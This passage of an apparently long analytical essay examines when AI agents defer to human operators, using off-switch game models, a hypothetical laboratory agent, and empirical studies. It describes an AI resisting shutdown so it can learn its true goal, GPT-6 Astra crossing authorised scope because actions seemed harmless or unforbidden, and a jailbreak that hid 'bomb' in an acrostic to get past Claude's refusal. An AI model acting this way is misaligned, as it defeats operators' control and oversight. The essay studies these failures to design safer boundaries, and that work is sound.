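*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the best-known formal model of deferring, supports the premise that an agent asks because it is uncertain. It describes a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but doesn't know how much the human would value a certain action. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The laboratory agent has the same three options. It can run the catalytic process, drop it, or propose it and accept the answer.

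Let *U* be the value of the process to the operators, where dropping it is worth zero. If the agent decides alone, it runs the process when the expected value E[*U*] is positive and drops it otherwise. If it asks, and the operators allow the process exactly when it benefits them, the result is *U* when *U* is positive and zero when it is not. The agent therefore gains this much by asking:

value of deferring = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

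The value is never negative, and it is positive whenever the agent thinks *U* might be either above or below zero. Even an agent that is 99 per cent sure the process is good has some reason to ask. When E[*U*] is positive, the formula gives the average harm that the operators' refusals would prevent. That harm shrinks quickly as the agent becomes more certain. If *U* is normally distributed with a mean of 1, the results are:

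| Standard deviation of *U* | Chance that the operators would refuse | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.004 |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.000002 |

Reducing the standard deviation from 2 to 0.5 makes an answer about 93 times less valuable. The robot in the game can still ask, because it loses nothing by asking. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, credit Freedman and Gleave with showing that the game's main results depend on this. If the laboratory agent instead loses 0.01 each time it waits for a reply, or 1 per cent of the value it expects from the process, it will ask when the standard deviation is 2 or 1. At 0.5 it will not ask, even though it is still far from certain and the operators would refuse about one such process in 44.

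Designers could try to keep the agent asking by making it less certain than its evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the robot less useful, and that the loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from. Capability gains usually give an agent more options, so the loss grows as the agent improves.

### When the operators make mistakes

An answer is also less useful if it might be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off. They prove that a robot certain of what the human wants has reason to wait for the human's answer only if the human never makes a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise concludes that a robot will keep deferring to a fallible human only if it is uncertain about the human's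 preferences.

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) reduces the choice of whether to defer to a human to two probabilities, the agent's estimate that the human prefers the action and the chance that the human acts rationally. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the agent should defer when the human is more likely to be right than it is. An agent that is 90 per cent sure should defer to operators who are right 95 per cent of the time, but one that is 97 per cent sure should not. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any belief the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and finds that the choice depends on only five statistics.

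Unequal costs can make the agent far less tolerant of mistakes. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adapts an example in which Rob, an AI assistant, may book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40. If Alice always answers correctly, asking has an expected value of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Rob gains only 0.5 by asking. If more than about 1.2 per cent of her answers are misleading, Rob does better by not asking. The same calculation for other ranges shows how quickly Rob's tolerance falls as its confidence rises:

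| Possible values of the booking | Rob's confidence that Alice wants it | Misleading answers that make Rob stop asking |
|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 60% | More than 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 90% | More than 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 99% | More than 0.01% |

If Alice gives one misleading answer in a thousand, Rob asks her when its confidence is 90 per cent but not when it is 99 per cent. She is equally reliable in both cases, and Rob may be wrong about how much it knows.

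Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. If 2 per cent of Alice's answers are misleading, Rob has nothing to lose by hearing her answer if it can still act as it likes, but it would book the hotel whatever she said. A laboratory's records could show an agent like this asking many questions, even though it never obeyed a refusal. To find out whether an agent defers, operators should therefore look at what it does after they say no.

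An uncertain agent won't necessarily want an answer. Neth points out that an agent designed to give extra weight to the worst outcomes may avoid information because it might be misleading. An agent may also avoid information if it thinks it might update its beliefs incorrectly. A sophisticated agent has good reason to think this, because it is a physical system that can malfunction and because exact updating is often too hard to compute.

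An agent that asks in order to learn what is best therefore defers only when it is uncertain, but designers don't have to build an agent that way. If the laboratory agent's boundary follows what the operators have approved, the agent must ask about the catalytic process however well it can predict the result. It still has to judge whether an old approval covers a new case, and it could judge wrongly, but it can't replace the approval with an estimate of the benefits. Designers could also require that the operators understand an action before the agent takes it, an option that belongs with the proposals for keeping a boundary in place.

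### What better chemistry leaves uncertain

The second premise assumes that knowledge of the world and knowledge of people's wishes always grow together. The laboratory agent may be unsure about *U* because it doesn't know what the process will do, or because it doesn't know how much the operators would mind the result. Suppose these two sources of doubt are independent, and that uncertainty about the chemistry contributes 3 to the variance of *U* and uncertainty about preferences contributes 1. The total variance is 4, so the standard deviation is 2 and an answer is worth 0.40.

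If the agent then learns everything relevant about the chemistry and still expects the process to be worth 1, the standard deviation falls only to 1. An answer is still worth 0.083, more than eight times the 0.01 the agent loses by asking. If preferences had contributed only 0.25 to the variance, the standard deviation would have fallen to 0.5 and the agent would have stopped asking. So learning the chemistry stops the agent from asking only if it already has a fairly precise idea of what its operators want.

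A more capable agent will probably understand people better, but watching them can't always reveal what they want. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes an "inference ceiling" that can limit a robot when it infers a person's goal by assuming the person acts in the best way to achieve it. The ceiling appears when every action that is best for one goal is also among the best for another.

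Suppose operators who care about signatures always use a signed bottle from the stockroom, while operators who don't care use signed and unsigned bottles equally often. The agent thinks both kinds of operator are equally likely, and sees its operators use a signed bottle. It can then be at most two-thirds sure that they care about signatures. If the laboratory has only signed bottles, both kinds of operator behave identically, so the agent can't learn which kind it has, however long it watches.

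The agent could still settle the matter by asking. This supports the view that even a very capable agent can remain uncertain about preferences after it is no longer uncertain about physics, and so have a reason to consult people. But it no longer has that reason once it has the answer.

### Learning first and deferring never

Yudkowsky objects to relying on uncertainty because an AI may want to learn what people prefer without giving up control. In Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an AI gives each of three utility functions, which score how good each outcome is, a one-third probability of being the true one. It begins to act on the first, sees its programmers approach the shutdown button, and concludes that the first must be wrong. It then gives the other two a probability of one half each.

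Suppose the AI scores 100 if it pursues the true goal, 0 if it pursues the wrong one, and 50 if it compromises. If it is shut down, people would score 70 on their own, because they are less effective but know what they want. Given only these options, the AI would prefer to be shut down. But it could also avoid shutdown, find out which goal is right and then pursue it, for a score close to 100. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

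Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged a similar limit. In their game, the robot can learn about the objective only from the human's decision. If it had other sources, it might disable its off switch, learn what it needed from them and then decide.

The laboratory agent can behave the same way without resisting anyone. It can read old emails, note what the operators buy and build a model that predicts their answers. Each source makes an actual answer less informative, until the agent expects to lose more by waiting for one than it would gain from having it.

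Arbital also considers making the uncertainty permanent, so that the AI always has something to learn. But an AI defers only if it believes that people's behaviour reflects the true goal, and then it can learn the goal by watching them. If it thinks no observation could reduce its uncertainty, it acts on the average of the possibilities.

Suppose the laboratory agent thinks that using an unsigned bottle is worth 10 if signatures don't matter and −4 if they do, and considers both equally likely. If it can't find out which is true, it uses the bottle because the average is 3, even though it thinks there is an even chance that the operators would object. Uncertainty leads this kind of agent to ask only when it expects an answer to change its decision and can't get the same information more easily elsewhere.

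### Russell's replies

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game* and founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), replied to Yudkowsky in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). The post illustrates Yudkowsky's argument with an AI that is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips and is unsure only about the colour. Russell objected that an AI could become certain of something so wrong only if its designers had assigned zero probability to every other possibility. An AI that started with a broad range of possibilities would narrow them gradually, acting cautiously and asking permission while it still had something to learn.

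Yudkowsky answered that the AI stops investigating when it no longer expects to find evidence worth the effort, which can happen before it is certain. The earlier calculation supports him, since the laboratory agent stopped asking while it still thought there was a 2.3 per cent chance of refusal. But it stopped because it expected to lose less than 0.01 by not asking. If its probabilities were accurate, the operators would lose very little on average, so serious harm requires the agent to be wrong about how much it knows.

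Russell also pointed out that gathering information is an action. An AI should also ask before using scarce resources or blocking the train tracks to learn more, but there is no reason to stop observations that are sure to be harmless. This answers part of the laboratory's problem well. The agent can study records it already has permission to read, but it should ask before taking over a reactor to find out how the operators respond. Russell's point doesn't explain why the agent would still ask once it had finished learning.

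Russell and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much a small error would matter. Russell imagined an AI that had ruled out people's true preferences but had settled on something so close that people would get at least 99.9 per cent of the possible benefit. He thought they would probably still be much better off than without the AI. Yudkowsky replied that any learning rule anyone knows how to write down would lead to something so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about. Neither proved his claim. According to the post, the central question was whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that could no longer be corrected.

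Another reply is that an agent that is rightly certain doesn't need to ask. Garber and colleagues prove a version of this, in which an AI that knows everything relevant that the human knows can do as well as possible without ever deferring. An agent that knows only what its operators want doesn't meet that condition because, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, the operators may know a fact it lacks. For example, the laboratory agent may understand its operators' priorities perfectly but not know that a technician will be working next to the reactor that afternoon. The operators also need some way to tell that the agent is right, and its confidence isn't independent evidence of that.

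### Confident and wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can make a shutdown instruction useless. Carey uses cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, in which an AI tries to achieve a human's goals while learning what they are. The AI can take a safe action worth 1 to the human or a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which value the risky action has.

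In one case in ten, the programmers have made a sign error, and the AI believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so the faulty AI takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. In half of those cases, or 5 per cent of the total, the human loses 50. This lowers the average result by 2.5, more than the 2 that the human could gain even if everything else went perfectly. Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty AI expects to lose value by obeying it.

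Forcing the AI to obey shutdown instructions helps in the simplest version. The human can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the AI starts the risky one, which gives an average result of 0.9. But if the AI can avoid situations where the human could give that order, the losses return.

The faulty AI in Carey ignores the human while still uncertain about the value of the risky action. Its uncertainty doesn't help because the true value, −50, isn't among the possibilities it considers. The laboratory agent could fail in the same way if it considered many theories about how its operators weigh yield, cost and purity but none in which they cared about radioactivity. It might then use carbon-14 without asking, even if it never became sure how they ranked those three. More evidence might not correct it, as with any agent whose hypotheses don't include the truth.

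*The Veto Variable* (2026) lists three conditions on which deference depends. The agent's uncertainty must match how often it is actually wrong, the human's decisions must be a good enough guide to what the agent should do, and the agent must have no other source of the information those decisions provide. Even if the first two conditions still hold, a capability gain can end the third by giving the agent new ways to learn about its operators.

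### Why a more capable agent might ask more

A more capable agent can also find reasons to ask that a weaker one would miss. If the laboratory agent understands radioactivity and knows how its operators treat other invisible hazards, it can predict that they would want to be asked about carbon-14, even if they have never heard of the isotope.

Better predictions can lead an agent to ask more questions even if the operators' preferences stay the same. Suppose running a new process is worth 1 per batch to the operators, except that one batch in 100 contains a contaminant and running it is worth −20. If the agent asks, the operators inspect the batch and always make the right decision, but the inspection reduces the value by 0.25. An agent that can't tell the batches apart expects 0.99 − 0.20 = 0.79 from running a batch without asking and 0.99 − 0.25 = 0.74 from asking first, so it never asks.

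A more capable agent has learned to recognise 5 per cent of batches as suspicious. One in five of these is contaminated, and none of the other batches are. Running a suspicious batch without asking has an expected value of 0.80 − 4.00 = −3.20, while asking first has an expected value of 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55. The agent therefore asks about the suspicious batches and runs the others without asking. The average result rises from 0.79 to about 0.98 per batch. Although the agent is now more certain about most batches, it asks more often than before because it can identify the few where asking improves the expected result.

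Garber and colleagues prove that, even when asking carries no penalty, a better-informed AI defers more in some games, and a better-informed human causes the AI to defer less in others. New information lets the two choose better when to act, and the best way to do so may involve more questions or fewer, so no simple rule connects how much an agent knows with how often it should ask.

One of their examples also shows why asking about everything can make the answers worse. An AI helps a woman delete files by running a program that is made for either the old or the new version of her operating system. Only she knows which version she has, and only the AI knows which version the program is made for. All four combinations of program and operating system are equally likely.

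| Her system | Program for the old version | Program for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | +3 | −5 |
| New version | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, she learns nothing about the program from being asked. She does best to refuse if she has the old version and agree if she has the new one, which gives an average of 1. The best arrangement is for the AI to run programs for the old version without asking, and to ask only about programs for the new one. She then knows that any program it asks about is for the new version, and the average rises to 1.75. Under this arrangement, the AI sometimes runs a program that she would have refused, at a loss of 1.

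Higher stakes can also give a more capable agent a stronger reason to ask. If a process has an expected value of 1,000 instead of 1, and the standard deviation grows in proportion from 0.5 to 500, the value of deferring rises from 0.004 to about 4.2. An agent that would not ask about a flask if asking reduced the value by 0.01 should readily ask before using a factory.

A capable agent may also be able to ask better questions. If it asks "May I use this process?", the operators have to work out for themselves what could go wrong. They can more easily judge a question like "This process is faster but leaves traces of mercury in the product; is that acceptable?" If clearer questions reduced misleading answers from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, an agent in Rob's position that was 90 per cent confident would have reason to start asking again. If they reduced the cost of an answer from 0.01 to 0.001,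 the laboratory agent would also have reason to start asking again when its standard deviation was 0.5.

These advantages depend on how the agent uses what it knows about its operators. The forum post *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?* calls learning what people want the easy step, since even a permanently misaligned agent would do it as a means to its own ends. An agent trying to respect its operators' decisions can use a good model of their objections to find the questions they would want it to ask. An agent trying only to raise the yield can use the same model to leave the mercury out of its request.

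## What current AI systems show

Current language models provide some evidence on whether improving systems recognise the limits of their knowledge and whether they stop at those limits. Most experiments test whether a model has enough information to answer a question. This is closest to the first meaning of "familiar", where the agent can confidently predict an outcome. Only a few results concern what people have permitted, and none comes from an agent that learned a conservative concept from approved examples.

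### A refusal that familiar names switch off

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, declines questions by default and answers only when something overrides the refusal. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced this mechanism in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They approximated the model's internal activity with 30 million features, which are patterns that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They identified which features seemed to cause a response, then strengthened or weakened those features in the original model to see whether the response changed.

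When Claude was continuing a text and had to name the sport Michael Batkin plays, it wrote "pickleball". When a user asked which sport he plays, it apologised and said it could find no record of him. Lindsey and colleagues found that a user's question activates a group of "can't answer" features whatever the topic. Features for unfamiliar names increase this activation, and features for known people and topics suppress it.

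| Question | "Known answer" features | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Strongly active | Basketball |
| Which sport does Michael Batkin play? | Too weak to stop the refusal | Declines |
| Name a paper by Josh Batson | Inactive | Declines |
| Name a paper by Andrej Karpathy | Weakly active | Names a paper he did not write |

Ideally, the laboratory agent's boundary would have the same structure. The model's refusal stays in place when a name is unfamiliar, so nobody has to list the unknown names in advance. Similarly, an agent that asks unless it recognises a step as accepted doesn't need a list of forbidden steps.

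The Karpathy case shows how this structure can fail. Claude recognised the name of Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, without knowing which papers he had written. When Lindsey and colleagues weakened the "known answer" features enough, Claude also declined the question about his papers. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that the refusal can switch off by mistake when Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. The laboratory agent could similarly recognise a supplier's name and mistakenly treat a product it had never handled as familiar. A model trained on more text will recognise more names but will also know more about them, and these case studies don't show whether recognition or knowledge grows faster.

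These examples also come from a single model, and Lindsey and colleagues chose them because the method had worked. The method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They often had to push features far beyond their normal levels to change a response, and strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make Claude decline the question about Jordan. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

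Two other cases show how a model handles parts and wholes. Claude will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but it refuses to write one for using them together, because the mixture produces toxic gas. In the other case, a prompt hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of four words and asked how to make one. Claude worked out the letters separately but never combined them internally into the concept of a bomb, so it began to answer a question it refuses when asked directly. These limits come from what Claude's developers allow, so they are closer to permission than to prediction. But an agent meant to judge whole plans can fail in the same way if it never puts the plan together.

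### Whether the features survive further training

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in three open models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked each model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they dropped names in between. "Known" here means that the model can recall facts about the name, whether or not anybody wants it to answer.

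They then used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. One of the second group responded to "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine", none of which exists. The best features worked for all four kinds of name and behaved as expected on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

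Ferrando and colleagues found these features in base models, which only predict text. They tested the features in the chat versions, which developers had trained further to hold conversations and decline some questions they can't answer. In the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. Removing the feature's influence from the model's weights made it decline far fewer than usual. The other two models showed similar but weaker effects. Ferrando and colleagues took this as evidence that the later training had reused a mechanism the base model already had.

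This result is encouraging for a boundary that has to survive changes in an agent, but it shows only that the feature still affects refusals, not that it still separates the same names. The feature could keep its effect on refusals while becoming worse at distinguishing familiar names from unfamiliar ones. Developers also use chat training mainly to change how a model responds, and Ferrando and colleagues did not measure whether the model's concepts of players or films had changed.

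Lindsey and colleagues found another sign that later training builds on earlier concepts. When they looked for features using only the kind of text a base model is trained on, they found very few that represented refusal. They suggest that a model first learns about many separate kinds of harm, and later training connects these to a general feature for harmful requests. A boundary built this way could move if the original concepts or the connections changed.

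Concepts can also become less tied to a particular way of expressing them. Anthropic found that, for each of the concepts "small" and "opposite", Claude uses some of the same features in English, French and Chinese. The proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. But translating a sentence doesn't change what it describes, so this is more like a change of encoding than the discovery of isotopes.

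A model's internal activity can also be more informative than its answers about itself. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew a name, its answers leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. In an older chat model, Gemma 2B, they found a feature that tended to be more active before wrong answers. When a random wrong answer was paired with a random correct one, the feature was more active before the wrong answer 73.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Operators could learn something from such a signal, but it would misidentify the wrong answer in more than a quarter of those pairs.

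### Better answers without more abstention

Early results in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, Nature, 2024) suggested that models become less likely to decline a question as they grow. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, commenting on the paper for Science Media Centre Spain, explained that larger and more extensively trained models do better on difficult tasks but tend to give plausible wrong answers instead of avoiding questions. According to the summary *Scaled-up Instructable Model Become Less Reliable*, human supervisors frequently overlooked errors on difficult questions. If the laboratory agent developed in the same way, it would give its operators fewer warnings, and its mistakes would be harder to spot.

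Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of examples in which newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still attempted tasks beyond their ability. They described these examples as anecdotal.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models more systematically. It combines 20 sets of questions that include more than 35,000 a model should not answer definitively. One asks how much of a drug to give a dog but omits the dog's weight, which the dose depends on. Others rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion or concern facts that have changed since the model's training data ended. A model abstains if it says it doesn't know, expresses uncertainty or points out what is missing. Its score is the share of these questions on which it abstains.

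The test covers several kinds of capability gain, and they affected abstention differently.

| Change to the model | Effect on abstention |
|---|---|
| Increasing Llama 3.1 from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters | Almost none |
| Training two models to reason at length before answering | 24% lower on average |
| Letting one of these models, s1.1, reason for longer | No improvement on one set of maths problems, worse on another |
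| Training Tülu 3 on example responses and then on preferences between responses | Better for most kinds of question, but worse when the context was incomplete |
| Then rewarding Tülu 3 for answers that a program can check | Worse |

The comparison of reasoning models is the most useful one here, because Kirichenko and colleagues compared each model with the version its developers started from, which removes most other differences. Reasoning training made s1.1 more accurate on answerable problems, as intended. But both reasoning models abstained less than their starting versions, even in maths and science, where developers had concentrated the training.

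Kirichenko and colleagues created some of the unanswerable problems by deleting the background information from ordinary maths and science questions, leaving only the final question. The reasoning models often invented the missing facts and then gave a definite answer. In the laboratory, an agent with this habit might receive an order form without a signature, assume that someone had signed the original and carry on.

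Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewards for correct answers are partly responsible. If a model scores 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or for declining, even a guess with a 5 per cent chance of being right scores 0.05 on average, so guessing is always better than declining. If a wrong answer instead lost 9 points, guessing would be better only when the model was more than 90 per cent likely to be right. Two models with the same knowledge and doubts could therefore abstain at very different rates because their developers trained them differently.

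More accurate models did not consistently abstain more or less. They tended to abstain more on one set of maths problems with missing information, but less on questions whose answers had changed since training. An agent whose operators have changed their rules is like a model with outdated facts, since what it has learned well may no longer be right.

Models abstained more often when Kirichenko and colleagues added instructions describing when to abstain, so the models could do better than they did by default. The researchers doubted, however, that instructions would fix the models' underlying difficulty in reasoning about uncertainty. A language model scored the responses, and its scores matched human judgements only 88 per cent of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

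The study tested models such as GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now well behind the best. Its results show that a capability gain can reduce abstention, but not whether the strongest models of 2026 abstain more or less than their predecessors. Even a perfect score would not show that a model asks permission before it acts. A model that reliably notices missing information might still place an order for a reactor without asking, because the order can include every relevant fact.

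### When a coding agent stops to ask

Much of Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) concerns Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The rate of these requests also rose faster with complexity than the rate of user interruptions.

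This fits the idea that an agent asks more when it is less certain, but the study compares tasks of different difficulty, not models of different ability. Suppose an old model asks about 5 per cent of simple tasks and 12 per cent of complex ones, while a new model asks about 3 per cent and 8 per cent. If complex tasks make up 20 per cent of the old model's work and 80 per cent of the new one's, the overall rate rises from 6.4 to 7 per cent, even though the new model asks less about each kind of task.

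Anthropic also warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features of the product may affect how often it stops. Claude itself sorted a sample of its stops by reason, and these were the most common:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops | What it needed |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | The user's preference |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | A fact about the software |
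| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user's meaning |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | A means of continuing |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | Permission |

Nearly half of the stops were about what the user wanted, and only about one in nine was a request for approval. Requests for credentials may not show deference, because an agent without a password may have to ask for it whether or not it respects anyone's limits. An agent could therefore ask many questions but rarely ask its operators for permission.

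Users also change how much they let an agent do. By default, Claude Code needs a person to approve each action, but users can turn on automatic approval for all actions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20 per cent of sessions, and those with around 750 did it in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when Claude finishes, asks something or is stopped by the user.

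Anthropic interprets this as experienced users changing strategy, from approving each step to watching for problems. That is plausible, though people who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start. If the laboratory's operators made the same change, fewer requests would reach them even though the agent's boundary had not moved. They could interrupt a long synthesis that was going wrong, but not call back an order the agent had already sent.

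Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its public interface for developers were irreversible, or about 8,000 of the 998,481 actions in its sample. One of the riskier groups, with an average risk score of 4.8 out of 10, involved moving metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories. Anthropic couldn't tell whether such actions happened in real laboratories or in simulations.

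People were also involved in some way in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. If complex tasks also contain more unfamiliar steps, an agent's own ability to recognise those steps matters more on complex tasks, because people check less of the work.

Capability was probably only one reason agents worked alone for longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose smoothly instead of jumping when Anthropic released a new model, which suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also contributed. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.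 People may have intervened less because they were paying less attention, or because there were fewer mistakes to correct.

Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous tasks, so how often it asks partly reflects its developers' decision. The argument that agents will stop deferring as they become more capable depends on the assumption that they ask only because they are uncertain. But developers can train an agent to ask more or less often without changing what it knows.

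### Crossing a limit that a model recognises

A model can also detect a problem with a question and answer anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models expressed more uncertainty in their reasoning than in their final answers, which were often definite. Some of this doubt may be stylistic, since developers had trained one of the models, s1.1, to write "Wait" and to criticise its own work. But *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable, yet fail to abstain when it isn't.

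Something similar happened when Claude, which had at first failed to recognise the request, spelled out the hidden word and began to answer. According to Anthropic, features that promote grammar and consistency pushed Claude to finish its sentence even after it had detected that it should refuse, and it refused in the next sentence.

More recent agents have crossed limits on their authority. In September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned actions in simulations more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That month, OpenAI announced that it had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model tended to exceed its authorised tasks without checking back (Rai, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, 2026).

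These cases don't show that either model mistook an unfamiliar action for a familiar one. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway. It reasoned, for example, that the action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. AISI cautioned that awareness of being in a simulation could have influenced some of this behaviour.

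Both reasons would defeat the laboratory agent's rule. If the agent goes ahead because "it is harmless", it relies on its own prediction instead of the operators' permission. If it goes ahead because "nobody forbade it", it treats a rule that allows only accepted actions as one that allows everything except forbidden ones. Making the agent better at recognising unfamiliar actions would not help, because it could draw its boundary exactly where the operators wanted it and still cross it for either reason.

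GPT-6.1 Astra also suggests that an agent can ask for permission less often for reasons unrelated to what it knows. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become less likely to stop before completing a task, but also pursued tasks without asking for permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. OpenAI had not yet established the cause, but training a model not to give up might also discourage it from asking for permission, since both interrupt the task.

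OpenAI reported that, in its own evaluations, GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. A newer model can still break a particular kind of restriction more often than its predecessor, even if it breaks fewer overall.

### The same boundary before and after an ontology shift

None of these studies tests the same learned boundary before and after a measured change in the model's ontology. Ferrando and colleagues followed a feature from a base model to a chat model, but did not measure such a change. Kirichenko and colleagues followed Tülu 3 through several stages of training, but they measured how often it abstained, not whether its abstentions still had the same basis.

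A direct test could use a simulated laboratory. Researchers would train an agent on accepted syntheses described only by their reactions, then give it a large set of new proposals and record which ones it asked about. Next, they would teach it about isotopes without giving it any new approvals. They could check that its world model had changed by testing whether it could predict which samples would set off a radiation detector. Finally, they would repeat the original proposals, add some that used carbon-14, and compare the agent's choices with the verdicts of operators who understood how carbon-14 differs from ordinary carbon.

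The researchers would also need a second copy of the agent that received the same amount of extra training, but in ordinary chemistry with nothing about isotopes. The new concept would be the more likely explanation if only the first copy began to ask less often, but if both did, the more likely explanation would be practice.

Researchers would have to compare the agent's decisions on each proposal before and after the update, because the agent could ask the same number of questions but about different proposals. Suppose it asks about 200 of 1,000 proposals both times, but 50 of the 200 are different. It now goes ahead with 50 proposals it used to ask about, and researchers would have to find out whether the operators would have wanted to be asked about those.

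The researchers could also look for the boundary inside the agent, but a feature that meant "accepted synthesis" before the update might mean something else afterwards, or might have split in two. Matching the old features to the new ones would raise the same translation problem that de Blanc tried to solve for small models. The agent's decisions are easier to compare, but they show its boundary only for the proposals the researchers thought to include.

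## Proposals for keeping a boundary in place as the agent changes

Several proposals aim to prevent updates from moving the laboratory agent's boundary, so that its designers don't have to retrain it after an update and hope the next one does less damage. The proposals differ in what they hold fixed while the agent changes: the operators' examples, the concept behind those examples, the limits of what the operators understand, or a test that the agent doesn't control.

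### Relearning from the original examples

Designers can store the examples that operators approved and have the agent relearn its boundary after every revision of its world model. The agent discards its old boundary, describes the stored examples in its new ontology and looks for a simple, narrow concept that covers them.

Armstrong recommends that an AI compare each new world model directly with its training examples, not with the last version of its rule. This can expose an ambiguity that the AI would otherwise miss. In Armstrong's example, all the training objects are either red cubes or blue eggs, and an AI that notices only colour learns to count red objects. It goes on counting them when red eggs appear, and when it later learns about shape, its rule still mentions only colour. If it had gone back to the training objects after learning about shape, it would have found that "red" and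 "cube" fit them equally well.

The laboratory agent might at first notice only reactions and learn the rule "uses a listed reaction", then later learn to read signatures. If it keeps the rule unchanged, it will still accept an unsigned bottle, because the rule doesn't mention signatures. If it goes back to the order forms, it will find that every approved run also had a signature, which gives it a reason to ask about the unsigned bottle.

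The examples still don't show which of their shared features matter. A cautious agent could require all of them and ask whenever one is missing, but it will notice more shared features as it learns. Suppose an ordinary new run has a 5 per cent chance of lacking any given shared feature, independently of the others. An agent that knows of one such feature asks in 5 per cent of runs. With 10 features it asks in about 40 per cent, and with 30 in about 79 per cent.

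The operators' answers can reduce this burden. Each time they knowingly approve a run that lacks a feature, the agent can stop requiring that feature, so it needs at most 30 such approvals to drop all 30. But the burden returns with the next batch of new concepts, and the operators may not understand those features. Relearning also restores old mistakes, such as the accepted synthesis that turned out to release a toxic vapour, unless someone has removed them from the stored examples.

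### Concepts that two world models must share

Designers would need to ask fewer questions if they could translate the old concept into the new ontology. De Blanc searched for the best available translation but did not show that a good one existed. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which a good translation must exist.

Their theorem concerns latent variables, which are quantities in a model that explain observations but are not directly observed themselves, such as the bias of a coin. Λ is a latent variable in the agent's old model, Λ′ is one in its new model, and *X*₁ and *X*₂ are two parts of the world that the agent can observe. *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss.

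| Condition | In symbols | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
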